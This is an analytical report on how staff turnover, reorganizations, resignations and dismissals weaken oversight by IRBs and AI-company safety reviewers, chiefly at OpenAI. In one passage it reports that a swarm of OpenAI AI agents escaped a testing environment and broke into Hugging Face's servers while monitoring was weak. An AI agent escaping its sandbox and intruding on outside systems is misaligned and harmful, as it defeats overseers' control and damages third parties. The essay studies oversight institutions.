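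The objection to outside investigators is also a case of a board becoming stricter, and there the interviewee did blame turnover. This is compatible with the worry that veterans are the conservative ones, because a newcomer may refuse something when he doesn't know that the board has always allowed it. A veteran may refuse the same thing because she remembers the one time it went wrong, and the board could become more lenient if she leaves and nobody else remembers. Whether turnover makes a board stricter or more lenient therefore depends on which past cases the departing members remember.

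The available figures on lax review come from a single period. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks and benefits, a central part of the board's task. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it.

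These figures can't show that boards had become laxer, since nobody had taken the same measurements earlier. They may also overstate the neglect, because a reviewer might have settled a point with the researcher before the meeting. The concentration on consent forms resembles the narrowing that Stark predicts for boards whose members stay a long time. To test for a link, someone would have to check whether panels with longer-serving members discussed fewer of the required topics.

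There is better evidence that boards' work has widened. A 2003 National Academies report, which Rosenfeld recounts, noted that institutions were increasingly giving IRBs duties not directly related to ethical assessment. It recommended renaming them "research ethics review boards" to bring them back to their purpose. Lidz and colleagues also found that boards often asked researchers to change their study designs, which many people consider outside a board's job.

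When the Surgeon General announced the review policy in 1966, he included social and behavioral research, as Stark shows using archives from the period. Social scientists are therefore mistaken when they say, as they often do, that rules meant for medical experiments gradually spread to their interviews and surveys. Institutions that gave their boards extra duties also did so deliberately, not through drift.

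Turnover does not appear to explain the widening. In the one relevant anecdote, a newcomer tried to narrow his board's reach. Ken, a statistician on a board that Stark observed, had joined it meaning to "set these people straight", and he pressed his colleagues to give advice on study designs without demanding changes. The board's standards were changing him too, as he said that he had learned a lot about protecting subjects and had more than met the others halfway.

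Inconsistency is a separate problem from drift, since a board can decide similar cases differently without moving in any direction. *IRB workload sharing strategy reduces board member fatigue* describes an institution that had both high member turnover and an inconsistent review process. This seems to fit Stark's prediction, but overload could also explain it. The most common complaint there was too much work, which can make members quit and make the remaining members careless. The institution hired trained staff to check protocols before the board saw them, which would help with either cause.

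### How often members and staff change

Testing these ideas requires knowing how quickly boards turn over, and the public figures are poor. Turnover is hard to infer from formal terms. Indiana University's *IRB membership* page sets terms of up to three years with unlimited reappointment, and the accreditation body AAHRPP describes the same arrangement for boards that follow Department of Veterans Affairs rules. Under such rules, one board could replace everybody within three years and another could keep the same members for decades.

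Some members stay for a long time. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* reports on interviews from 2000 with 32 lay members, who had served for more than eight years on average. But interviews with serving members make membership look more stable than it is, because people who leave quickly are rarely there to be interviewed. Suppose that a board has ten seats, that five people keep theirs for ten years and that the other five seats change hands every year. Half the members at any time are long-serving, but 50 of the 55 people who sit on the board over the decade stay only a year.

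The paid staff who prepare cases and advise members also remember past decisions. In a salary survey reported in Relias Media's *Staffing remains a big issue for IRBs in 2016*, nearly 24% of respondents said their department had lost staff in the previous year, and most of the others reported no change. The figure doesn't show what share of staff left or how experienced they were. The professional association PRIM&R ran a newer survey of the workforce in 2024 but promised the results only to its members and participants.

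No published study appears to have followed one board through a change of members and compared its decisions before and after. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) identified the lack of long-term research as a notable gap in work on ethics review generally. The closest study is *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria* (Schober, Klee and Trautinger, 2024), which analyzed every project submitted to one university's commission between 2018 and 2023. It covered the types of projects, how long the evaluation took and how the commission voted, but leaves open whether the commission treated similar projects similarly as its membership changed.

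Researchers could run a direct test by giving one board the same invented protocol every few years, noting which members had left in between, and comparing the answers. This would repeat Stark's exercise with the 18 boards, but at one of them over time. The test wouldn't be difficult to design, but it would be hard to get permission and to keep the remaining members from recognizing the protocol.

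### How far the comparison reaches

IRBs and AI companies are most alike in how they reason. An IRB must decide whether risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits", a test that leaves as much to judgment as the word "sufficiently" does in OpenAI's framework. IRB members and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group therefore both have reason to rely on the last case. Both also face new technology for which the last case is a bad guide. Rosenfeld mentions gene editing and whole-genome sequencing as subjects where boards have had to set precedents.

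OpenAI's commitment to document the advisory group's reasoning makes no exception for undisputed approvals, so it goes further than the federal rule requires of an IRB. The entries may still lack detail, because the fear of liability that leads universities to keep thin minutes could easily affect a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

IRBs are a poor comparison for company advisory groups mainly because IRBs have binding authority. Federal rules require IRB review, and university officials may not approve a covered study that the board has refused. If half the members resign, the university has to find others or stop the research that needs their approval. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can decide without its advisory group. When an experienced IRB member leaves, the board loses knowledge and perhaps some consistency, but it can still reject studies. A company's advisory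 group can lose influence as well as knowledge, and studies of IRBs offer little guidance on that loss of influence.

IRBs also have more chances to recover from turnover than a group that reviews a few major releases a year, because they see a steady flow of protocols. New members soon build up their own precedents, even if these differ from the old ones. An IRB must also include laypeople as well as experts, whereas OpenAI's group consists of company leaders, and a single reorganization could move several of them at once.

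A legal mandate can also weaken when the people who enforce it leave. In *Rising Above Fear, Rutgers HRPP Trainer Rallies for OHRP*, Defino (2025) reports that the US government laid off Molly Klote, the director of the federal office that oversees IRBs, six months into the job. It also dissolved the office's advisory committee. The boards still had to review research, but they had fewer experienced people in Washington to ask what the rules meant.

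## How reviewers lose influence through reorganizations, resignations and dismissals

Unlike an institutional review board, a review group at an AI company usually has to rely on informal influence to change a decision. Reviewers can lose that influence when a reorganization separates them from the people who listened to them, when the most worried among them resign, or when a dismissal makes the rest afraid to object.

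### Influence without authority

The most detailed accounts of how reviewers depend on personal ties come from two sets of interviews with AI ethics staff. Both sets predate the first safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2023, and most participants dealt with problems such as unfair or toxic outputs, not catastrophic risks. But these staff held much the same position in their companies as an advisory group that leadership may overrule.

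Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly and keen to help, but the ethics staff seldom had the authority to require changes, and product teams facing a launch date often had no time for their suggestions. The staff got results by persuasion. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, asked around to find out who had the most influence on a team, so that those people would be in the room when he presented his results. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Ayesha needed engineers' time but had to be careful how often she messaged them.

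Managers without such a contact might never deal with the ethics staff. Siva, a director at a large company, bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team, and said he hadn't needed to. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on 26 interviews at eight companies between February and July 2023. One participant's team had no product of its own and had to find products to work on. Another relied on "folk knowledge" to learn which systems needed an audit and which the team couldn't audit yet. Participants had a good deal of control over finding and measuring problems but much less over fixing them, and many had little idea how product teams reached their final decisions.

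Written procedures did not always help. One scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures recalled being told before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ahlawat and colleagues still concluded that established release reviews gave ethics teams more power in negotiations.

Reviewers may also lose influence when an executive who supports them leaves, even if every reviewer stays. Participants at several companies credited particular executives with getting them money and staff, and with taking their side when a safeguard conflicted with a product team's plans. Without such an executive, reviewers may be less likely to win those disputes.

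### Reorganizations and broken ties

James, a doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had three different bosses during a three-month internship at a large technology company. His team was looking for evidence that adding friction to a product would save the company more than it cost. He couldn't access knowledge that might have kept him from repeating projects others had already tried. In his view, managers experimented with the company's structure as they did with its platform, making small changes to see what improved the numbers.

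His story is direct evidence of lost knowledge, although it comes from one intern. The loss of influence is an inference by Ali and colleagues, who reason that the frequent reorganizations several participants mentioned could disrupt the relationships ethics staff depended on. They don't describe a case in which a reorganization made a product team stop listening.

A working relationship depends on two people, so turnover ends relationships faster than it removes reviewers. If 20% of staff change jobs each year, independently of one another, 64% of reviewers are still in place after two years. A tie between a reviewer and an engineer lasts only if both stay in their jobs, and the chance of that is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%. If the reviewer reaches the engineer through a manager, all three must stay, and the chance falls to about 26%. A reorganization could break as many ties in a day without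 anyone leaving the company. These figures may be too pessimistic, since people can stay in touch after a move, and a former contact may introduce the reviewer to a new team.

Layoffs also reduce reviewers' influence. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought that an ethics team's work "can be wiped out overnight", and several participants lost their jobs before or after the interviews. In one case, a company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work. The volunteer was unlikely to have the same standing with product teams.

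Neither study can show how large the effect is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the most serious complaints may be missing from the study. Neither study counted how many recommendations product teams accepted before and after a reorganization, a comparison that is necessary because recommendations often go unimplemented even when teams are stable. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that their clients or employers did not implement.

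A more recent case from OpenAI also shows reviewers losing an argument for reasons unrelated to turnover, even though they could reach the people in charge. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Twenty House Democrats later wrote to OpenAI about the incident. Their letter, described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier. The employees thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

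Managers may also reorganize to give reviewers more influence. OpenAI moved its safety team into its research organization in 2026. According to The Next Web, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, reasoned that safety staff would then have a say in decisions about a model from the start, instead of being a final checkpoint before launch. Critics argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Both views could be right, because daily contact with the people who build a model may make it easier for reviewers to change a training plan but harder to oppose the release months later, when their own managers want the model to succeed.

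### When the most worried people leave

Resignations could weaken a review group even if the company replaced everyone who left with someone equally skilled. Suppose the reviewers disagree about how dangerous the company's models are. Those who worry most see releases go ahead that they would have stopped, and they may feel responsible for the result. If they leave first, the group drifts toward being less worried, even though nobody has changed their mind. The company may then hire people who fit in with the remaining staff, and a release that would once have caused an argument goes through without one.

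The economist Albert Hirschman made a general version of this argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality are among the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvement. He also thought that complaints get some of their force from the possibility that the person complaining will leave. A reviewer who might resign publicly therefore has some bargaining power, but loses it by resigning.

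A made-up review group of ten shows how much it could matter which reviewers leave. Three members are very worried, and each has a 60% chance of objecting to a borderline release. The other seven each have a 10% chance, and everyone decides independently. The worried members then leave, and the company replaces some or all of them with people like the other seven.

| Very worried members | Other members | Average number of objectors | Chance that at least one objects | Chance that at least two object |
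|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 97% | 81% |
| 1 | 9 | 1.5 | 85% | 46% |
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 65% | 26% |

The group keeps its size and written powers, and someone will probably still object even after the worried members leave. But the chance of two objections falls by about two thirds, and executives may find a single objector easier to overrule. If three members had left at random and the company had hired from the same mix of people as before, the average number of objectors would have stayed at 2.5. In a real meeting, people also react to one another, so the remaining members might speak up more once they realize that nobody else will, or keep quiet because no one else has gone first.

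For turnover to weaken oversight this way, worried people have to leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, and the company has to replace them with less worried people. Their objections must also have made some difference, because if executives were already ignoring them, the departures would change little.

According to Fortune (2024), around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, most of them within a few months. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, moved to Anthropic and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) he believed OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and wasn't ready for the consequences. He suspected that many of the others who had resigned agreed, though he couldn't speak for all of them.

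Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of a particular bad decision, and he left partly to do a different kind of work, including writing. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit that September, warning that AI might well cause human extinction.

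David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 matters for oversight because of the work he had done there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) identifies him as the former head of transparency work on the safety team. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework then in force and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought that AI companies needed redundant safety systems like those at nuclear plants and busy airports, and that new rules and laws would not be enough by themselves. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*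 (2026), OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

By Robinson's account, the problems came before his resignation and caused it, so his leaving looks more like a result of weak oversight than a cause. It may still have made matters worse, because someone who has drafted the rules and seen 12 launches knows where the launches departed from the rules. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's remark that three and a half years had put him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". OpenAI had grown so fast that it would have had few veterans even if nobody had left, which makes each one harder to replace.

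The resignations show that some worried people leave, but not that they leave at a higher rate than others, because people who quit for more money or shorter hours rarely publish an essay about it, and worried people who stay rarely make the news. Finding out would require asking reviewers how worried they are and checking a few years later who has left.

Factors other than worry also affect who leaves. Dave, in the study by Ali and colleagues, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who would find any serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Anyone who took over the role would have faced the same pressure. Some of Robinson's critics online proposed that people who resign on grounds of conscience should disclose how much company stock they hold and have sold. They meant it as a jibe, but money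 also affects who leaves. If people with valuable stock can best afford to resign on principle, those who do will tend to be long-serving, and the company will lose their experience as well as their dissent.

### Critical replacements and influence from outside

The selection argument fails if a company keeps hiring people who are just as critical as those it loses. OpenAI did so to some extent after 2024. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026 by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes how the three came to the company. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of the testing group Apollo Research, and Tomek Korbak had worked on alignment at Anthropic. People who worry about AI often want to work at the companies building it, so a company may find such replacements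 easily.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By Korbak and colleagues' count, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, which suggests that the company still had worried employees after the departures of 2024. But signing a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues takes less courage than objecting alone to a release, and the signatures don't show how many of these employees had any part in reviewing models.

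OpenAI became more cautious in the weeks before Robinson resigned. It cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models. But it took these steps after the Hugging Face breach, when it was under heavy outside pressure, so they are weak evidence of how much influence its reviewers normally had.

People who leave can sometimes do more from outside. Leike and the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman took their expertise to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Robinson's essay reached far more people than an internal memo would have, and he repeated its message a week later in an NPR interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Sharma, by contrast, said he would withdraw from view for a while.

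A reviewer who leaves may have more influence over lawmakers and the public but much less over any particular release. They can criticize the company's general direction, but they can't read the next model's test results or ask for another week of testing. The knowledge that made their criticism persuasive also goes out of date.

### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

Former employees can influence a company from outside only if they are free to talk about it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

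Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers.

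The documents and OpenAI's own reversal establish that the terms existed. How much criticism they suppressed can only be inferred, since nobody can count what people decided not to say. The terms could also have affected current reviewers. When former colleagues can't explain why they left, the people who take over their work may not learn about a problem until they run into it themselves.

The episode is also the clearest case of a former employee changing OpenAI's conduct. Because Kokotajlo had refused to sign, he was free to confirm what others could not discuss, and within days the company gave in and changed the wording of its contract. That change had little effect on its products, so the episode doesn't show that public criticism from a former employee would stop a release.

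### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

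OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but that it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In a 9 October statement, which appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies". OpenAI also denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

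The researchers gave different explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, she had received the access for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She wrote that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

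Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can detect what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. According to the open letter, he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

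More allegations emerged later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspicion that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the independent group Redwood Research. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained.

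Much of the dispute is over what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Other staff can avoid the same outcome by following the rules if OpenAI is right, but if the researchers are right, staff can't be sure which conversations with outsiders are safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer of them.

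The company's concern about information should be taken seriously, because a frontier model's design is valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But an outsider can't judge whether the response was proportionate without knowing what the three are supposed to have shared. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said at the time that he didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic and possibly damaging step.

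OpenAI had been in similar disputes before. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported that it had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and Izmailov had spent time on one. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that the supposed leak was a brainstorming memo he had shown to outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false" (quoted in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). The facts differ in each case, and the company may have been right in some and wrong in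 others.

### Whether the remaining staff went quiet

Korbak and colleagues sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They feared that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI had communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Wang warned in a social media post that anyone who did either could be dismissed next without learning why.

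Colleagues could become afraid even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. They have to judge their own risk from what they know, which is that three safety researchers with many outside contacts suddenly lost their jobs over violations the company hasn't described publicly. Someone who had planned to send a worrying test result to an outside expert might now wait for written permission, or decide that the result was less worrying than they had thought. OpenAI's denial that it punished the three for speaking out might reassure staff who believe it, but they could still speak less because the denial doesn't define what they are allowed to share.

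The evidence that this has happened is weak. The people who wrote the letter had already left when they described the mood inside, and they had a personal interest in the dispute. Forlini found signs that OpenAI's employees were still debating in the week after the dismissals, which suggests that staff had not gone silent, at least with one another. In 2024 Kokotajlo complained of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AI risks, yet two years later hundreds of employees signed a public petition. Employees may regain the confidence to speak up, or newcomers may arrive who don't know why their predecessors were careful.

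Better evidence would come from inside the company. An investigator could compare how many concerns staff raised before and after October 2026, how often they contacted outside evaluators, and whether people who had objected to earlier releases kept objecting. Staff might also have raised fewer concerns because there was less to worry about, particularly while OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models. It would be stronger evidence if staff stopped raising concerns in writing but still mentioned them in private.

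The dismissals also broke working relationships. METR lost its technical contact at OpenAI, and people at other companies lost the person they had been negotiating with on monitorability. A successor could take over Korbak's or Balesni's duties, but would have to earn these outsiders' trust while OpenAI's staff were unsure how freely they could talk to people outside the company.

In the 2024 dispute, journalists could compare Altman's statements with the exit agreements. The main evidence in the 2026 dispute is an internal investigation that OpenAI has not published. In a letter to the company on 29 October, House Democrats asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

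## What happened to the work of dissolved safety teams at AI companies

OpenAI broke up three safety teams between May 2024 and early 2026, and in August 2026 it denied having broken up a fourth. It generally moved the remaining staff to other jobs in the company, so many of them could still have answered questions about their old work, unlike the researchers it dismissed in October 2026. But it often split up a team's work, and some of that work changed hands again within two years.

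Two of the four teams appear in a 2023 plan, from when OpenAI gave up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information, describes three teams that replaced Willner's division. Safety Systems worked on the safe release of models, Superalignment on AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on safety assessments.

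| Team | Mandate | Leaders | How it ended and who took over | Public commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI smarter than all humans combined | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Both resigned; about 25 people went to other teams | 20% of computing power: not delivered, and no known heir |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Miles Brundage | Brundage resigned; the work went to the chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams | No measurable promise; most of the advisory work is untraceable |
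| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | Seven people went to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist | Projects from AGI Readiness: untraceable |
| Preparedness, from late 2023; end disputed | Assess catastrophic risks from models and design protections | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | A separate leader for each risk, reporting to Saachi Jain | Preparedness Framework: continued, with some promises dropped in 2025 |

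### Superalignment and the promised computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Leike wrote at the time that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Much of OpenAI's long-term safety research therefore depended on one team.

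*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the best account of the promise, based on interviews with about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. They all said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI set each team's allocation every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power blocked its more ambitious ideas.

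According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2% in April 2026, on the company's oldest hardware. Whether that broke the promise depends on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of the total in the last year.

Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year. The three interpretations then give very different schedules:

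| Interpretation | Owed over four years | Owed by May 2024, after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 80 units | about 17 units |
| 5% every year | 20 units | about 4 units |
| 1% to 2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 20 units | about 1 to 2 units |

If the New Yorker's percentages use the same base, the team received about 1 to 2 units. OpenAI was then far behind schedule under the first two interpretations and on schedule under the third. Even under the third, which is generous to OpenAI, the company had yet to provide at least nine tenths of the promised total when it broke up the team.

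OpenAI's four-year promise of 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 doesn't expire until July 2027, but outsiders don't know of any new recipient. The promised compute would also be a much smaller share of OpenAI's supply by now. If the total supply had grown tenfold since the promise, 20% of the old supply would be 2% of the new one.

Superalignment is the team that most plausibly lost influence because a member left. Sutskever, a cofounder and board member, voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five sources told Kahn that the team had more trouble getting compute after that dispute. Sutskever had been the only member with enough political capital to argue for its share. Others could still cite the 20% compute promise, but he was the one who might have persuaded the company to honor it.

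One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If so, executives had never treated the promise as binding, and Sutskever's absence mattered less. The two accounts are compatible if the shortage began early and got worse. The dispute itself might also have turned executives against the team, even if Sutskever had stayed.

Leike's resignation in May 2024 looks more like a result of his team's problems than their cause. He wrote that for months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Salib (2024) argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, people who believed AI was deadly serious would have left only if the company had plainly stopped supporting that work. He also thinks the team had not simply become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike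 could then easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable instead of leaving.

Salib's argument is weaker than it looks. Sutskever had tried to remove Altman, the chief executive, and that alone was reason enough to leave. Leike went on to do similar work at Anthropic, so he was not giving up his best chance to make AI safe. Salib also doesn't consider that OpenAI may have changed its mind about methods. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach based on rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. That could have been a sincere change of strategy or a convenient way to present a cut to safety work.

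Some of the work continued. Goldman (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher who refused to sign the exit agreement, said that August that some of the remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This suggests that some of the people and projects were transferred. The team's claim on compute was not, because there was no longer a team to make it.

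### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Brundage's resignation produced the most detailed public record of a handover at OpenAI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduces his farewell message. In it, he wrote that the economic research group, until recently part of his team, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. He was helping Achiam take over some other projects for Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was still building. The remaining staff would join other teams, but Fortune noted that he did not specify how.

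This looks like a proper transfer for the economic research, with a named, senior new owner. The projects that went to Achiam fared worse. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved Achiam's seven staff elsewhere in the preceding weeks. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. He became chief futurist and left that post in July.

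The projects therefore lost their second team after about 16 months, and the person who had taken them over left OpenAI five months later. If each handover preserves 80% of what people know about a project (an invented figure), two handovers preserve 64% and three preserve 51%. To learn in late 2026 what had happened to one of Brundage's projects, someone would have to find a former member of either team who had worked on it.

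Superalignment did technical research, which OpenAI moved elsewhere four months before it announced Mission Alignment. The teams' similar names have still caused some confusion. Gizmodo, in a timeline of safety leaders leaving OpenAI, guesses that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor. Anyone who assumed this would have concluded in 2025 that OpenAI still had a dedicated team for controlling superintelligence.

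Brundage's reasons for leaving support more than one interpretation. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable at a company, and he had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders probably wouldn't find this controversial. Obsolete quotes a commenter who suspected he had given up because executives weren't listening, but Brundage's message doesn't confirm that.

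OpenAI may have lost more than Brundage's project work when he left. Colleagues told him they were sorry to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He replied, in effect, that they could do it themselves, because people almost always overestimate how much speaking up will hurt them. The loss was small if his colleagues believed him, but if they kept relying on a few bold people, they now had one fewer, and nobody had taken over that part of his job.

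### Who led Preparedness

The Preparedness team did the work closest to a release review. Its three known heads each led it for less than a year.

OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from college in 2020, took over day-to-day management. Obsolete's accounts of this change differ. That October, it wrote that OpenAI had given Mądry's safety duties to a different team and "effectively deprioritized" them, but cited no cut in staff or budget. In April 2025, it reported only that Candela had taken over the team.

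Candela stepped down in the spring of 2025, after about eight months. The next known head is Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026. For most of the time in between, Preparedness had no publicly known head.

A head who stays for eight months can't compare this year's review of a model with last year's from memory. Patwardhan and other deputies may have provided continuity that a list of heads doesn't show. But a new head who arrived ten months after the previous one left would have had to learn the reasons for past decisions from those deputies or from the files.

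### The summer of 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). His work included model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, he told staff he was leaving.

Heidecke left after OpenAI merged safety with research. Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, temporarily replaced Heidecke and reported to Glaese. In a memo that WIRED saw, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, which made safety harder to coordinate.

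The merger may have changed less than the headlines suggested. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondary source, relays a report by The Information from earlier in 2026 that safety already reported to Chen, the head of research. If that is right, the arrangement was months old, and the merger's new step was to put Glaese between Chen and the head of safety. The head of safety would then be one level further from the top, but perhaps in closer touch with the people training the models.

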